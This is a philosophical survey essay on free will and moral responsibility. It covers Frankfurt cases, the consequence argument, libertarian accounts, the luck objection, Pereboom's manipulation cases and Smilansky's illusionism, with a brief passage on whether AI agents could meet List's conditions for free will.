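Black needs a sign to predict what Jones will do. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face always twitches when he is about to decide one way, and never when he is about to decide the other. According to a common objection, the "flicker of freedom", which Uzquiano describes in *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, Jones had an alternative after all because he could have given a different sign. The usual reply is that this alternative is too slight to matter, since it is hard to see how the ability to twitch could make someone responsible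 for a robbery.

A more serious objection concerns whether the sign guarantees Jones's decision. If it does, an incompatibilist can deny that Jones decides freely once the sign has appeared. If it doesn't, Jones could still change his mind after Black has decided not to intervene. Frankfurt says in a footnote that earlier events don't have to determine the sign itself, but a libertarian can then locate Jones's freedom in the moments before the sign. In *Ginet's Argument against Frankfurt Cases*, Loutensock complains that the philosopher Carl Ginet does something like this when he makes Jones's responsibility depend on whether Jones could have prevented the sign. Loutensock thinks this assumes the principle Frankfurt is attacking. But if Frankfurt's story relies on a sign that guarantees the decision, it also assumes that a guaranteed decision can be free, which incompatibilists reject.

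*Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, written by a compatibilist, calls Frankfurt's strategy a bad one and says that his stories shouldn't change the mind of anyone who starts out believing the principle. John Martin Fischer, in *Responsibility and Control* (1982), argues that an incompatibilist could accept Frankfurt's conclusion and still think that determinism rules out responsibility. One reason might be that Black never affects what Jones does, whereas determinism would apply to every step of Jones's decision. Frankfurt's case gives good reason to think that having no alternative isn't in itself an excuse, but it doesn't show that responsibility is compatible with determinism.

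### Wanting to want something

In a 1971 article, Frankfurt examined what free will is. People want things, and they also care about which of their desires moves them to act. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to move you to act. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, he thought that having free will means being free to will what you want to will.

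He illustrated this with drug addicts. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. When he takes the drug, his will is not free, because it isn't the will he wants. A "wanton" addict doesn't care which of his desires he acts on, so his will isn't free either. A willing addict is pleased to be moved by his craving. According to Scanlon, this addict acts freely and is responsible for taking the drug but lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that he wants to act on the desire that moves him. His addiction, like Black, would have made him take the drug anyway.

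A person's will can match her second-order volitions even if only one future is possible, so this view is a form of compatibilism. The philosopher Gary Watson raised the best-known objection in 1975. He argued that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should count as what the addict really wants any more than his craving does. If it needs the support of a third-order desire, that desire will need support too.

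Frankfurt later answered the regress by comparing the person to someone checking a sum, who can stop without being arbitrary once she is confident that further checks would give the same result. Similarly, a person can commit himself to a desire without reservation, and Scanlon notes that Frankfurt's later articles put more emphasis on this wholehearted identification. This is a good answer to the regress, but it leaves out where the commitment came from. Someone could become wholehearted through brainwashing, and manipulation arguments against compatibilism are based on this possibility.

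### Responding to reasons

Fischer later developed his own account with Mark Ravizza in a 1998 book. One of their examples is a learner driver in a car with dual controls. She steers right, but if she had tried to go any other way, the instructor would have taken over and steered right himself. She can't make the car go anywhere else, but she is still guiding it. Fischer and Ravizza think responsibility requires this kind of control, not the power to make something else happen.

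They judge whether a person has this control by looking at the process that actually produced the act. In Jones's case this is his ordinary deliberation, so they leave Black out and ask what that deliberation would have led to in other circumstances. If Jones had seen a police officer outside the shop, he would have walked on. If he had been acting on an irresistible urge to steal, he would have gone in despite the officer. The process also has to be the person's own, which they think depends partly on how he sees himself.

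Fischer and Ravizza require the process that produces an action to recognise reasons, including moral ones, in a regular and intelligible way. It only has to lead the person to *act* on a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation. If it had to respond to every good reason, nobody would be to blame for acting against their better judgement. Fischer and Ravizza think that a process that can respond to one such reason can respond to others.

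Alfred Mele objected with the case of a man who is so afraid of going out that he hasn't left his house for years. He misses his daughter's wedding next door, but he would run outside if the house caught fire. Because his decision-making responds to one very strong reason, Fischer and Ravizza's account seems to imply that he is responsible for missing the wedding, which is hard to believe. They can reply that a fire would set off a different process, such as panic, so his running outside would be no evidence about the process that kept him at home. This may be right, but they have no general rule for telling one process from another. It may be better to require that the process lead the person to act on a reasonable range of strong reasons, even though the boundary will be vague.

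### Luther's refusal

In 1521 Martin Luther refused to take back his criticism of the Roman Catholic Church, and is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other." In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett treated this as a free act without alternatives, since we hold Luther responsible for it even if he really couldn't have done anything else. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

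Luther couldn't bring himself to recant, and the man with the sweets couldn't bring himself to take one because of his horror of blood. A good account of free will should explain how the two differ. The simple conditional analysis doesn't, because each would have acted otherwise if he had chosen to. Frankfurt's 1971 account does better, since Luther presumably wanted his convictions to guide him, while the other man would probably rather not have his horror of blood. Fischer and Ravizza's account also helps, because Luther said he would recant if scripture or plain reason convinced him that he was wrong, whereas no argument would have persuaded the other man to take a sweet.

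Both of these explanations work whether or not Luther could literally have recanted, which seems to favour Dennett. List could reply that if a stroke had left Luther unable to say anything except "Here I stand," saying it wouldn't have been a free choice. But Frankfurt's principle covers that case, since this Luther would be speaking only because he couldn't do otherwise. List's other reason for requiring alternatives is that free will without them is a "watered-down" notion. This is somewhat persuasive as a claim about what people ordinarily mean by free choice, but it doesn't show that blame requires alternatives.

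### List's three conditions

List proposes that anything has free will if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** It is an agent in List's sense, acting on beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** There is more than one course of action that it could take.
- **Causal control:** Its actions depend in the right way on its beliefs, desires and intentions.

The third condition involves two tests. Suppose a committee member raises her arm to vote. Her intention to vote caused this, in List's sense, if her arm would have stayed down without the intention and would still have gone up in similar circumstances in which she had it. The exact state of her brain fails the first test. If a few neurons had fired differently, she would probably still have intended to vote, and her arm would still have gone up. List therefore treats the intention as the cause of the action, while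 accepting that some brain state has to carry it out.

He supports the second condition by arguing that we can't use people's beliefs and desires to explain what they do without assuming that they have options. When political scientists explain a vote, they assume that the voter could choose between several parties, compared them in light of her goals and picked one on that basis. We usually want to know why someone did one thing rather than another. Options that nobody takes can also affect our predictions, since adding a dish to a menu may change which of the other dishes people order.

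In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List extends his point about gravity to options. He argues that we should believe in whatever our best explanations require, as long as it fits with the rest of science. He points out that nobody concludes unemployment is unreal because it doesn't appear in quantum mechanics.

The philosopher Gideon Rosen asked whether these explanations need only the options that people *think* they have. List replies that decision theorists already distinguish the options available to someone from the smaller set that she considers. This is a good reply, but the veal may count as available just because the diner would get it if she ordered it, and that conditional can be true in a deterministic world. To explain her order, we need to know that she compared the dishes, preferred the pork and would have got whichever one she asked for. We don't obviously need to assume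 that she might have ordered the veal in exactly the same state of mind. List's argument shows that we need options to explain choices, but not that the options must be open in the sense he wants.

A chess computer is an awkward case for List because, like a person, it compares the available moves and picks the one it scores highest. He says it has no free will, because we can explain its play just as well by a fixed rule that takes each position to the next one. The same goes for a thermostat. But we have no practical way to explain what people do without talking about their choices.

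List applies the same conditions to AI systems. He argues that we have good reasons to treat some of them as agents that choose between options, especially when we can't explain their behaviour in simpler terms, but he doesn't claim that any current system has free will. Frank Martela goes further in a 2025 paper that List discusses, arguing that agents built on large language models have "functional free will". List would drop the word "functional" because it suggests a lesser kind of free will. He also thinks a system could have free will without being conscious or able to understand morality. Meeting his conditions is therefore not enough to deserve blame, and a free will sceptic could accept that a machine or a person meets them while denying that anyone deserves blame.

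### One physical future, two possible orders

List's boldest claim is that several actions can be possible for a person even if physics allows only one future. Suppose a number represents the complete physical state of the diner and her surroundings. The only law of physics doubles the number at each step and subtracts 7 if the result is more than 7. If she starts in state 1, she goes to 2 and then 4. If she starts in state 3, she goes to 6 and then 5, because 12 minus 7 is 5.

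A psychological description of her is less detailed. She is reading the menu in states 1 and 3 and hesitating in states 2 and 6. She orders the pork in state 4 and the veal in state 5.

| | First moment | Second moment | Third moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical history A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| What the diner does in A | Reads | Hesitates | Orders the pork |
| Physical history B | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| What the diner does in B | Reads | Hesitates | Orders the veal |

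Neither physical history branches. But if we describe only what the diner does, the two histories are the same until she orders, so hesitating can lead to either dish. On List's definition, an act is possible for an agent at a given time if she performs it in some physically possible history that matches her actual one up to that time, when both are described at the level of agents. So while the diner in history A is hesitating, she can order the veal, although she is in state 2 and will order the pork.

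List defends this definition by looking at how we use the word "can". The linguist Angelika Kratzer argued that we always use it relative to certain constraints, even if we don't state them. Given the available transport, you can get from London to Paris by plane, train or overnight bus, but given how much money you have, perhaps you can only take the bus. According to List, a judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise means "given his capacities as an agent", not "given the position of every particle".

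*No Easy Compatibilism* notes that compatibilists who say we can do otherwise have usually had to deny that the past is fixed or that the laws of nature are, and that many philosophers are unwilling to do either. In the example, the two histories have the same laws but different physical pasts. List holds fixed only the past as described at the level of agents.

List's view also depends on psychology leaving out some details. Suppose psychologists discover that the diner in state 2 is remembering some tough veal, while in state 6 she isn't. Once they include the memory in their description, each kind of hesitation leads to only one order. List accepts that a fully deterministic psychology would rule out free will as he defines it. He thinks we are unlikely to get one, because factors such as genes and upbringing explain only part of the variation in what people do.

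### Is this just ignorance?

Anyone who knew the diner was in state 2 would know she was about to order the pork. The obvious objection is that her order looks open only to people who don't know her state.

List replies that this only repeats what he has already granted, that the physical level is deterministic. The two histories match at the level of agents whether or not anybody knows the numbers. He also mentions a proof, with Marcus Pivato, that a world could have no lowest level and alternate between deterministic and indeterministic levels. It would make no sense to ask whether such a world was deterministic overall.

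List is right that the openness he describes isn't ignorance, because someone who knew all the numbers would still agree that hesitating can lead to either dish. But this is a fact about hesitating in general, and the diner is in one particular state. Her actual past and the laws of nature leave her only the pork, so the veal is not metaphysically open to her. If she feels that it is, she is under an illusion of choice, and List's definition doesn't change that. The world without a lowest level doesn't help either, because people worry that *our* world may have a deterministic lowest level.

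This kind of openness is also very common. If we describe a die only by what we can see as someone throws it, all six results are possible, yet nobody thinks the die chooses. List agrees that free will requires more than such openness. He says a person's act isn't just luck if she endorses it and her intention makes the difference, as in Luther's case.

Other critics argue that physical details can affect what a person is able to do. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* makes this point with its "atomic slit case". In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) uses a probabilistic model based on assumptions List is committed to, and argues that physical determinism does rule out doing otherwise at the level of agents.

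A simpler example is a lock jammed by a tiny piece of grit. A description of only the woman at the door and what she can see doesn't rule out her opening it, but she can't. List mentions a possible amendment, which also requires that she would succeed if she tried. The amended definition correctly implies that she can't open the door. But suppose a fault in a diner's brain, too small to appear in a psychological description, prevents her from even trying to order the veal. She would still succeed if she tried, so the amended definition wrongly implies that she can order it, which is the same problem raised by the man with the red sweets.

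In a deterministic world, an ordinary diner's brain state also guarantees that she won't order the veal, so List needs some other way to distinguish her from the diner with the fault. Fischer and Ravizza seem to offer the best one. If the waiter says that the pork has run out, the ordinary diner will order the veal, but the diner with the fault still can't.

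## Free will as incompatible with determinism

Incompatibilists can accept that an ordinary diner differs from one whose brain fault would stop her from ordering the veal whatever the waiter said. But they think this difference isn't enough for free choice, because in a deterministic world the past and the laws of nature rule out either diner ordering the veal.

Libertarians and most free will sceptics share this objection. According to Waller, incompatibilists also tend to agree with compatibilists that someone acting at gunpoint or under a compulsion isn't free. Libertarians and sceptics disagree about whether anyone has the extra control they think free will requires. Sceptics think nobody has it, either because determinism is true or because even an undetermined act wouldn't be free.

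Libertarians claim that we have free will and that free will requires some of our behaviour to be undetermined. These claims need separate support. As Capes argues in *Libertarianism and Agentive Experience*, even if we could tell from experience that some of our choices are undetermined, this wouldn't show that libertarians are right, because many compatibilists think free will can exist with or without determinism. Libertarians also need an argument that determinism would rule out free will.

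### The consequence argument

In 1983, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known argument that free will is incompatible with determinism. He argued that if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and of events before we were born. Neither the laws nor those events are up to us, so our acts aren't up to us either.

He also gave a formal version. Let H be a complete description of the world at some time before there were any people, let L be all the laws of nature, and let P be "the diner orders the pork". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in seven steps, which in words are:

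1. Necessarily, if H and L are both true, P is true. (This follows from determinism.)
2. So necessarily, if H is true, then if L is true, P is true. (This restates the first step.)
3. So nobody has, or ever had, a choice about the fact that if H is true, then if L is true, P is true. (Nobody has a choice about what is logically necessary.)
4. Nobody has, or ever had, a choice about H.
5. So nobody has, or ever had, a choice about the fact that if L is true, P is true.
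6. Nobody has, or ever had, a choice about L.
7. So nobody has, or ever had, a choice about P.

Steps 5 and 7 rely on a transfer rule that van Inwagen called Beta. Under this rule, if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about the fact that if p is true then q is true, then nobody has a choice about q. For example, if we have no choice about the sun exploding, and no choice about the fact that life on Earth will end if it does, then we have no choice about life on Earth ending.

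The rule is invalid as van Inwagen first stated it, although it looks obvious. Suppose a woman could toss a coin but doesn't. She has no choice about the fact that the coin doesn't land heads, because she can't make it land heads. She also has no choice about the fact that if the coin doesn't land heads, it isn't tossed, because she could make that false only by tossing the coin and getting tails, which she can't ensure. The rule then implies that she has no choice about whether to toss the coin, but she does.

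Van Inwagen accepted this kind of counterexample and changed what "no choice" means. In the new sense, nobody has a choice about whether something is true if nobody can do anything such that, if they did it, it *might* be false. The woman now has a choice about the coin's not landing heads, since it might land heads if she tossed it. *How to Make Beta Better* argues that the revised argument is logically valid.

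However, the repair makes the premises harder to accept. On one view, laws of nature are just summaries of everything that ever happens, including in the future. Some later event might then make L false whatever the diner does, though this gives her no power over the laws. *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* (Gustafsson, 2017) shows that only one of the two premises, about the past or about the laws, needs the stronger reading. An incompatibilist can therefore make the weaker claim that nobody can act so that the laws *would* be different, as long as she also makes the stronger claim that nobody can act so that the past *might* be different.

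Early compatibilist critics rejected the transfer rule by appealing to the conditional analysis, which has problems of its own. The philosopher David Lewis instead questioned the premise about the laws. He thought that if the diner had ordered the veal, the laws would have been slightly different, allowing events to take another course shortly before her decision. Her order wouldn't have caused the laws to be different, so a compatibilist can say that she was able to order the veal without claiming she had the power to break a law of nature. Other compatibilists hold the laws constant and say that the past would have been different, all the way back to the Big Bang.

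Lewis held fixed only the remote past. Gustafsson replies that the remote past seems fixed because it is past, not because it is remote. If everything up to the moment of the order is fixed, no earlier departure from the laws can lead the diner to order veal, so ordering veal would itself have to break a law.

This reply seems right if "can" means that an option is metaphysically open. But then the argument mainly shows that determinism leaves only the pork open to the diner in that sense. Compatibilists deny that the veal must also be open in that sense for her to choose freely. The argument makes their position look stranger but doesn't refute it.

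### Kane's undetermined efforts

The libertarian Robert Kane allows that some free acts are determined. Luther's character may have left him unable to recant, but he could still be responsible for refusing if he had helped to form that character through earlier undetermined choices, which Kane calls "self-forming actions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes how these actions are supposed to work.

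Suppose the diner is tempted to slip out without paying. She thinks she ought to pay but wants to keep the money, and she tries to resist the temptation. Kane says the strength of her effort is indeterminate, much as a particle may lack a definite position and momentum. Whether her effort succeeds is undetermined, just as it can be undetermined whether the particle gets through a barrier. Whichever she chooses, she chooses for a reason, and her choice makes that reason the one she most wants to act on.

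Kane compares this to a man who hits a glass tabletop, trying to shatter it. Even if it is undetermined whether the glass will break, he may well be responsible if it does, because he was trying to break it. The comparison fits if the diner pays, since she was trying to resist. To cover the case in which she leaves, Kane later proposed that she is making two efforts at once, one to choose to pay and one to choose to leave, so that either way she succeeds at something she was trying to do.

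It is odd to say that someone is *trying to choose to pay*, as opposed to trying to decide whether to pay, and it doesn't seem rational to try to make two incompatible choices at once. More seriously, the man is responsible for the broken glass only if he was free in trying to break it, so Kane has to explain why the diner's efforts are free. He says that they reflect character and motives she formed through earlier free choices, but this can't be true of her first free choice.

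### Steward and the power to settle things

In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Helen Steward argues that determinism would rule out agency itself, in animals as well as people. She counts absent-mindedly scratching your head as an exercise of agency, along with much of what cows and spiders do. Clarke reconstructs her main argument in *Agency and Incompatibilism*. When an agent acts, something is up to it, such as whether, when or how it moves. For this to be up to the agent, the agent must settle it at the time. But nothing can settle a matter that is already settled, and if determinism is true, everything has been settled since the beginning of time. So there are no agents in a deterministic world.

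Steward explains the idea in *Do Animals Have Free Will?* (The Philosophers' Magazine) with a medieval distinction between one-way and two-way powers. Copper sulphate has a one-way power to dissolve in water, because it can't refrain from dissolving if the conditions are right. You have a two-way power over your arm, because you can raise it or not raise it in exactly the same conditions. Instinct gives a dog its general aims, but often leaves the dog to decide whether to urinate now or chase a stick.

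On this view, a thermostat is not an agent, even though its behaviour is goal-directed, because it has to switch on the heating when the room is cold enough. Steward (2022), in *Animal Agency*, suspects that the same is true of a paramecium, whose direction depends on a few factors such as the temperature and acidity of the water. If these fix its movements, it has nothing left to settle and, like robots and self-driving cars, is not an agent. A bacterium points itself in random directions when it tumbles, but Steward distinguishes settling something from its happening by chance, so random tumbling wouldn't make the bacterium an agent either.

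Steward holds that agency requires an open future. In her view, a cow wandering across a field is an agent if it makes movements that didn't have to happen in just that way at just that time. The cow doesn't have to think about its options or believe that its future is open.

Clarke objects that there is more than one kind of settling. Suppose he reads about the Kennedy assassination and makes up his mind that Oswald acted alone. He has settled what he believes, which he hadn't done before, even if conditions at the beginning of the world guaranteed that he would form this belief. Similarly, a cow might settle which way to go by turning left, even if earlier events guaranteed the turn. Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, also thinks Steward's claim needs a stronger case.

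Steward accepts that the laws of physics apply to people and cows. In a 2023 interview with Stephen Law, she says that these laws constrain what we do but might not determine it. She argues that astronomers' success in predicting the planets doesn't show that everything is so orderly. Nobody can predict where a $100 bill dropped in a windy St Mark's Square will land, an example she takes from Nancy Cartwright. This is a fair warning against generalising from planets, but it isn't evidence against determinism, since a fully determined wind could be just as hard to predict.

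Steward's view also has a consequence that is hard to accept. If physicists discovered that determinism is true, she would have to conclude that no cow had ever walked across a field, at least in the sense in which walking is something an agent does. It seems more reasonable to conclude that walking doesn't require an open future. Steward would answer that we know there are agents, and that this is a good reason to doubt determinism.

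### Mitchell's biological case

The neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell defends free will on biological grounds in *Free Agents* (2023). He argues that physical events on the smallest scale don't fully determine what happens next, so the way a living thing is organised can also affect the outcome, and that evolution has favoured organisms that use this for their own ends. In his view, what an animal does often depends on what a pattern of brain activity means to it, for example that a predator is near, rather than on exactly which neurons fire.

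Mitchell traces agency back to single cells and credits bacteria with more of it than Steward does. In his view, a bacterium already acts for its own reasons when it combines information about its surroundings and moves towards food. Animals with brains can consider more options, and people can also think about their own reasons. Random activity in the brain can help by producing new options or breaking a deadlock, while the animal's goals guide which option it takes.

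This is a plausible account of how organisms came to control their behaviour, but much of it would still be true in a deterministic world. A computer program can break a tie with numbers that only look random. The usefulness of variable behaviour therefore doesn't show that the variation is undetermined, and Mitchell has to rely on his claim about physics to show that it is.

### Is an undetermined act just luck?

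Suppose the diner leaves without paying, but might have decided to pay right up until she made her decision. Then there is a possible world, exactly like ours up to that moment, in which she pays. Her character, thoughts and efforts are the same in both worlds, so nothing about her beforehand explains the difference. The difference seems to be luck, and it is hard to see how she could deserve blame for bad luck.

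Christopher Franklin replies that her reasons explain whichever choice she makes. Her desire for the money made her more likely to leave and caused her to do so, though it didn't guarantee that she would. If she had paid, her desire to do the right thing would have played the same role. This explains why she left, but less clearly why she left *rather than* paid, because she had both desires in both worlds.

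Kane replies that if efforts are indeterminate, two efforts can't be exactly the same, so the comparison between the two worlds makes no sense. But the objection seems just as strong if the two worlds are only as similar as they can be. The tabletop case helps Kane more, because it shows that chance doesn't always excuse what someone does. The man who breaks the glass can't say it was just luck. However, he made one effort and got what he was after, whereas the diner made two, and the question is why one succeeded and not the other.

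Alfred Mele considers a young boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy, although there was a chance that he would. It seems harsh to deny him any credit because of that chance. By making many such choices, he can gradually change how likely he is to behave well, and so become more responsible for what he does. This makes the luck in any single choice less troubling, but it assumes that the boy deserves some credit for his first good choice, which a sceptic will deny.

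Mitchell can place much of the chance earlier, when it affects which options and memories come to mind. If the diner happens to remember her father's honesty and pays because of it, her decision reflects her values and isn't random. Mele has developed a view of this type, in which the decision can follow from her judgement without any further chance. But whether she remembers her father is still luck, and if that memory guarantees her decision, an incompatibilist can't easily say that the decision is up to her.

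Derk Pereboom, a leading sceptic, raises a related problem he calls the disappearing agent. If the diner's reasons for paying and leaving are equally strong, and earlier events make each choice about 50% likely, then nothing settles which she will choose. *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (Caruso, 2014) explains why Pereboom thinks libertarianism could avoid this only if the agent herself causes the decision, and her causing it isn't just a matter of events inside her. Steward's view is broadly of this kind. Other philosophers, including Mele, think luck remains even if the agent causes the decision in this way, because nothing explains why she caused one decision and not the other.

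Pereboom's own objection to agent-causation comes from physics. Suppose the laws of nature give the physical part of a certain kind of act a 32% chance of occurring on each occasion. Over 10,000 independent occasions, the laws make it very likely that between 3,100 and 3,300 of these acts will occur. If agents freely settle each one, the total could keep falling in that range only by an extraordinary coincidence. Steward could deny that the laws fix a probability for every act. But she would then need the laws to have gaps for living things, and quantum mechanics, as physicists usually understand it, doesn't have them.

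None of the three libertarian accounts fully answers the luck objection, but the objection threatens deserved blame more than it threatens agency. Whether the diner pays or leaves, she does it on purpose and for a reason, even if chance partly determined which reason she acted on.

### Making yourself from scratch

Galen Strawson argues that nobody can be ultimately responsible for anything, whether or not determinism is true. In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), he starts from the idea that when you act for a reason, you do what you do because of the way you are. To be ultimately responsible for the act, you would have to be ultimately responsible for the way you are, at least in the respects that led to it.

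Strawson argues that nobody is ultimately responsible for the way they are. To be responsible for the way you are, you would have to have chosen it. But you would have made that choice because of the values and preferences you already had, so you would have to be responsible for those too. That would require an earlier choice, and so on, and nobody can complete an endless series of choices.

Steward describes a similar argument in the interview with Law. At ten you may have chosen friends who influenced the adult you became, but you chose them because of what you were like then, which was the result of your genes and upbringing. She rejects the idea that a person's character dictates what he does. Strawson can reply that if a person's character doesn't fully explain his choice, the rest is luck, and luck can't make anyone ultimately responsible.

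Compatibilists can accept that nobody creates himself but deny that blame requires self-creation. We don't normally ask whether a thief chose his own greed before we blame him for stealing. This is probably the best reply, but it doesn't refute Strawson's conclusion about *ultimate* responsibility. The remaining disagreement is about whether we need that kind of responsibility to deserve blame.

### Professor Plum

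Pereboom agrees with Frankfurt that blame doesn't require alternatives. Frankfurt's Black needed a sign of what Jones would decide, and incompatibilists could object if the sign guaranteed the decision. Pereboom's example avoids this objection. Joe is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only after paying more attention to the moral reasons, which he can do at any time. If he paid more attention to them, a device in his brain would make him claim the deduction. He never does, and he claims it without the device intervening.

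Nothing guarantees Joe's decision, because he could always start paying attention a moment later. He could have escaped blame by setting off the device, but he had no idea that it existed, so Pereboom doesn't think this alternative explains why he is to blame. One could reply that Joe is to blame because he could have paid more attention.

For Pereboom, the real threat from determinism is that it places the source of our acts outside our control. He argues for this with four cases in which Professor Plum decides to kill White for personal gain. In each case, Plum satisfies the main compatibilist conditions. He is often selfish, so the decision is in character. His desire to kill isn't irresistible, and it is the desire he wants to act on. His thinking also responds to reasons, since he would have decided against the murder if he had expected it to cost him more. The cases differ in what determines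 his decision:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to think. This makes his reasoning more selfish and guarantees that he will decide to kill White. Without it, he wouldn't have.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, so that he would make this decision in these circumstances.
3. His community trained him to reason selfishly, before he was able to resist or change the training.
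4. He had a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws guarantee his decision.

Pereboom thinks Plum clearly isn't to blame in the first case. He sees no relevant difference between the first case and the second, because it shouldn't matter whether the scientists acted seconds or decades before the murder. He also sees none between programming and training, or between training and ordinary determinism. He concludes that Plum isn't to blame in any of the cases, and that the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision in all of them.

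Some compatibilists suggest that the difference is that other people control Plum in the first three cases but not in the last. Pereboom answers by replacing the scientists with a machine that formed by accident, which doesn't seem to make Plum any more responsible. A better candidate is a difference between the first two cases. The button in the first diverts Plum's reasoning from the course it would otherwise have taken, while the programming in the second gives him the only character he has ever had. Fischer and Ravizza could say that the process is his own only in the second case. But they would then have to blame a man whose makers designed him to commit the murder, which many people will find almost as hard to accept.

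Michael McKenna takes the opposite approach and starts from the ordinary case, where it isn't clear at the outset that Plum is free of blame. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, then it isn't clear in the first case either, where the scientists press a button. Pereboom replies that someone who is undecided about ordinary determinism should be open to new evidence, and the button case may provide it. This is reasonable, but someone who is very confident that ordinary people deserve blame can take the four cases as a reason to blame Plum even when the scientists press the button. The argument is strongest for people who are sure that Plum is blameless in the button case but unsure whether determinism rules out blame.

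### What most sceptics deny

In *Determined* (2023), the biologist Robert Sapolsky argues from science for scepticism about free will. To explain why a man pulled a trigger, he looks at the man's neurons a second earlier, his hormones that morning, his childhood, his genes and the culture he grew up in. Sapolsky finds no gap in this history where free will could enter, and he challenges his opponents to find a neuron that fires independently of that history. Philosophical critics, including Fischer, object that compatibilists don't think free will requires such a gap. A full causal history counts against compatibilism only when combined with an argument like van Inwagen's or Pereboom's. The science can still matter to a compatibilist, because it may show that a particular person was much less able to respond to reasons than he seemed.

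Most free will sceptics accept that people act for purposes but deny that they deserve blame or praise. Pereboom argues against *basic* desert, which means deserving blame just for having knowingly done wrong, regardless of whether the blame does any good. In all four cases in his argument, Plum wants White dead, thinks about how to benefit from it and acts on his decision, and the argument would make no sense if he didn't.

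Pereboom also keeps a forward-looking form of responsibility. If the diner slips out without paying, a friend can ask her why she did it and whether she thinks it was right. The friend is asking for her reasons, in the sense of Anscombe's question "Why?", and hopes she will recognise what she did wrong.

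## Free will as an illusion worth keeping

Pereboom thinks people could stop believing that anyone deserves blame and still live well. The philosopher Saul Smilansky agrees that nobody has libertarian free will, but thinks it is mostly good that people believe they have it. In *Free Will Denialism as a Dangerous Gamble*, Smilansky (2024) warns that no society has ever tried to live without such beliefs.

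### Three claims

Someone who calls free will an illusion may be making any of three claims:

- **We don't have it.** Pereboom and Galen Strawson hold that nobody has the free will needed to deserve blame.
- **Our experience misleads us.** The psychologist Daniel Wegner, for example, argued that people are under an illusion of conscious causation.
- **The false belief does good.** This is Smilansky's view, which he calls Illusionism.

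A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Pereboom accepts the first and rejects the third. If choices feel undetermined when they aren't, a compatibilist could accept the second and still say we have free will.

Smilansky accepts only part of the first claim. He thinks compatibilism is partly true, and in *Further Thoughts on Compatibility Dualism* (2025) he complains that many writers take him for a sceptic who adds some compatibilism for practical reasons. The website Information Philosopher lists him among those who deny both free will and moral responsibility, which is a common misreading.

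### Half a compatibilist

Suppose a man chooses schnitzel over spaghetti for lunch. Compatibilists and sceptics agree that he would have had the spaghetti if he had preferred it. They also agree that, if determinism is true, he would choose the schnitzel again under exactly the same conditions. Smilansky concludes that they disagree about which of these facts matters, and he sees no reason why the answer has to be the same in every situation.

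Compatibilist freedom seems to be all anyone could want when choosing lunch. It also matters to a woman who compulsively washes her hands dozens of times an hour. If therapy cures her, she is freer than before, even if determinism is true and the therapy was bound to work.

Smilansky (2024), in *The Reality of Free Will*, argues that this kind of control can also justify blame. A junior manager keeps parking in the spaces for disabled drivers, although he knows they need them. When a disabled colleague complains, he says he can't help being that sort of person and asks whether she has heard about determinism. She asks what is stopping him from moving his car. He has no good answer, and Smilansky thinks his employer could fairly fine him.

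Smilansky's other example is a man who spends the best years of his life in a terrible prison. He is guilty and meets every compatibilist condition for deserving punishment. But he didn't choose the factors that made him a criminal, and given those factors he was always going to end up in prison. Smilansky thinks the man's punishment is just in one way and unjust in another.

The penalties in the two cases also differ in severity, which may explain some of our unease about the prisoner. Many people would feel less uneasy if he were serving a short sentence in decent conditions, though he would have had no more control over what formed him. Smilansky can reply that his point also applies to praise, where nobody suffers.

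### What the illusion protects

If both views are partly true, people could in principle believe both. Smilansky doubts that most people could live that way. He fears that once they stopped believing in libertarian free will, they would stop taking responsibility seriously at all rather than settle for compatibilism. He thinks the illusion protects three things in particular.

The first is the special status of innocent people. If nobody is ever truly to blame, then everyone is innocent, and punishing someone who did nothing no longer seems uniquely terrible. Smilansky worries that courts would gradually accept weaker evidence because more convictions would deter more crime. He is less worried about dramatic cases, such as framing a scapegoat to prevent a riot.

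The second is a sense of achievement. Suppose a mother devotes decades to her children despite poverty and hardship. If her efforts were just the inevitable result of earlier events, her children could still be glad of them, as they might be glad of a reliable car. But Smilansky thinks deep gratitude, which credits her for what she did, would no longer make sense.

The third is remorse. *Is Free Will a Necessary Fiction?* quotes a passage in which Smilansky says we often want a wrongdoer to blame himself and feel guilty, which he is unlikely to do if he has fully accepted that he could not have acted otherwise. The same thought can also do damage before the act. A diner tempted to leave without paying may find it easier to go if she knows she can say afterwards that she wasn't to blame.

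Smilansky advises leaving the illusion mostly alone. In another passage, which the website Skeptic Ink quotes, he says that the illusory beliefs are already in place, so nobody needs to induce them. He also doesn't think people could live by beliefs they fully recognised as false. In *Free Will Denialism as a Dangerous Gamble*, he argues that people should first reform inhumane punishments and give moderate compatibilism another chance, and rely on illusion only where these fall short. He accepts that philosophers can question the illusion in their work, but thinks even they shouldn't take their conclusions fully to heart.

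Smilansky admits that this is "somewhat demeaning". *Is Free Will a Necessary Fiction?* objects that his view could encourage systematic deception. Leaving a false belief alone is different from spreading it, but the difference is hard to maintain in practice. If a pupil asks whether people have free will, a teacher who agrees with Smilansky has to tell the truth, change the subject or lie.

### Is compatibilism shallow?

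Smilansky calls compatibilist justice "shallow" because it ignores that people don't ultimately control what they are like. Lenman (2002), in *On the Alleged Shallowness of Compatibilism*, asks how the alternative could be any deeper. Smilansky thinks ultimate justice requires libertarian free will, which he considers incoherent. But if ultimate justice requires something incoherent, then it is incoherent too.

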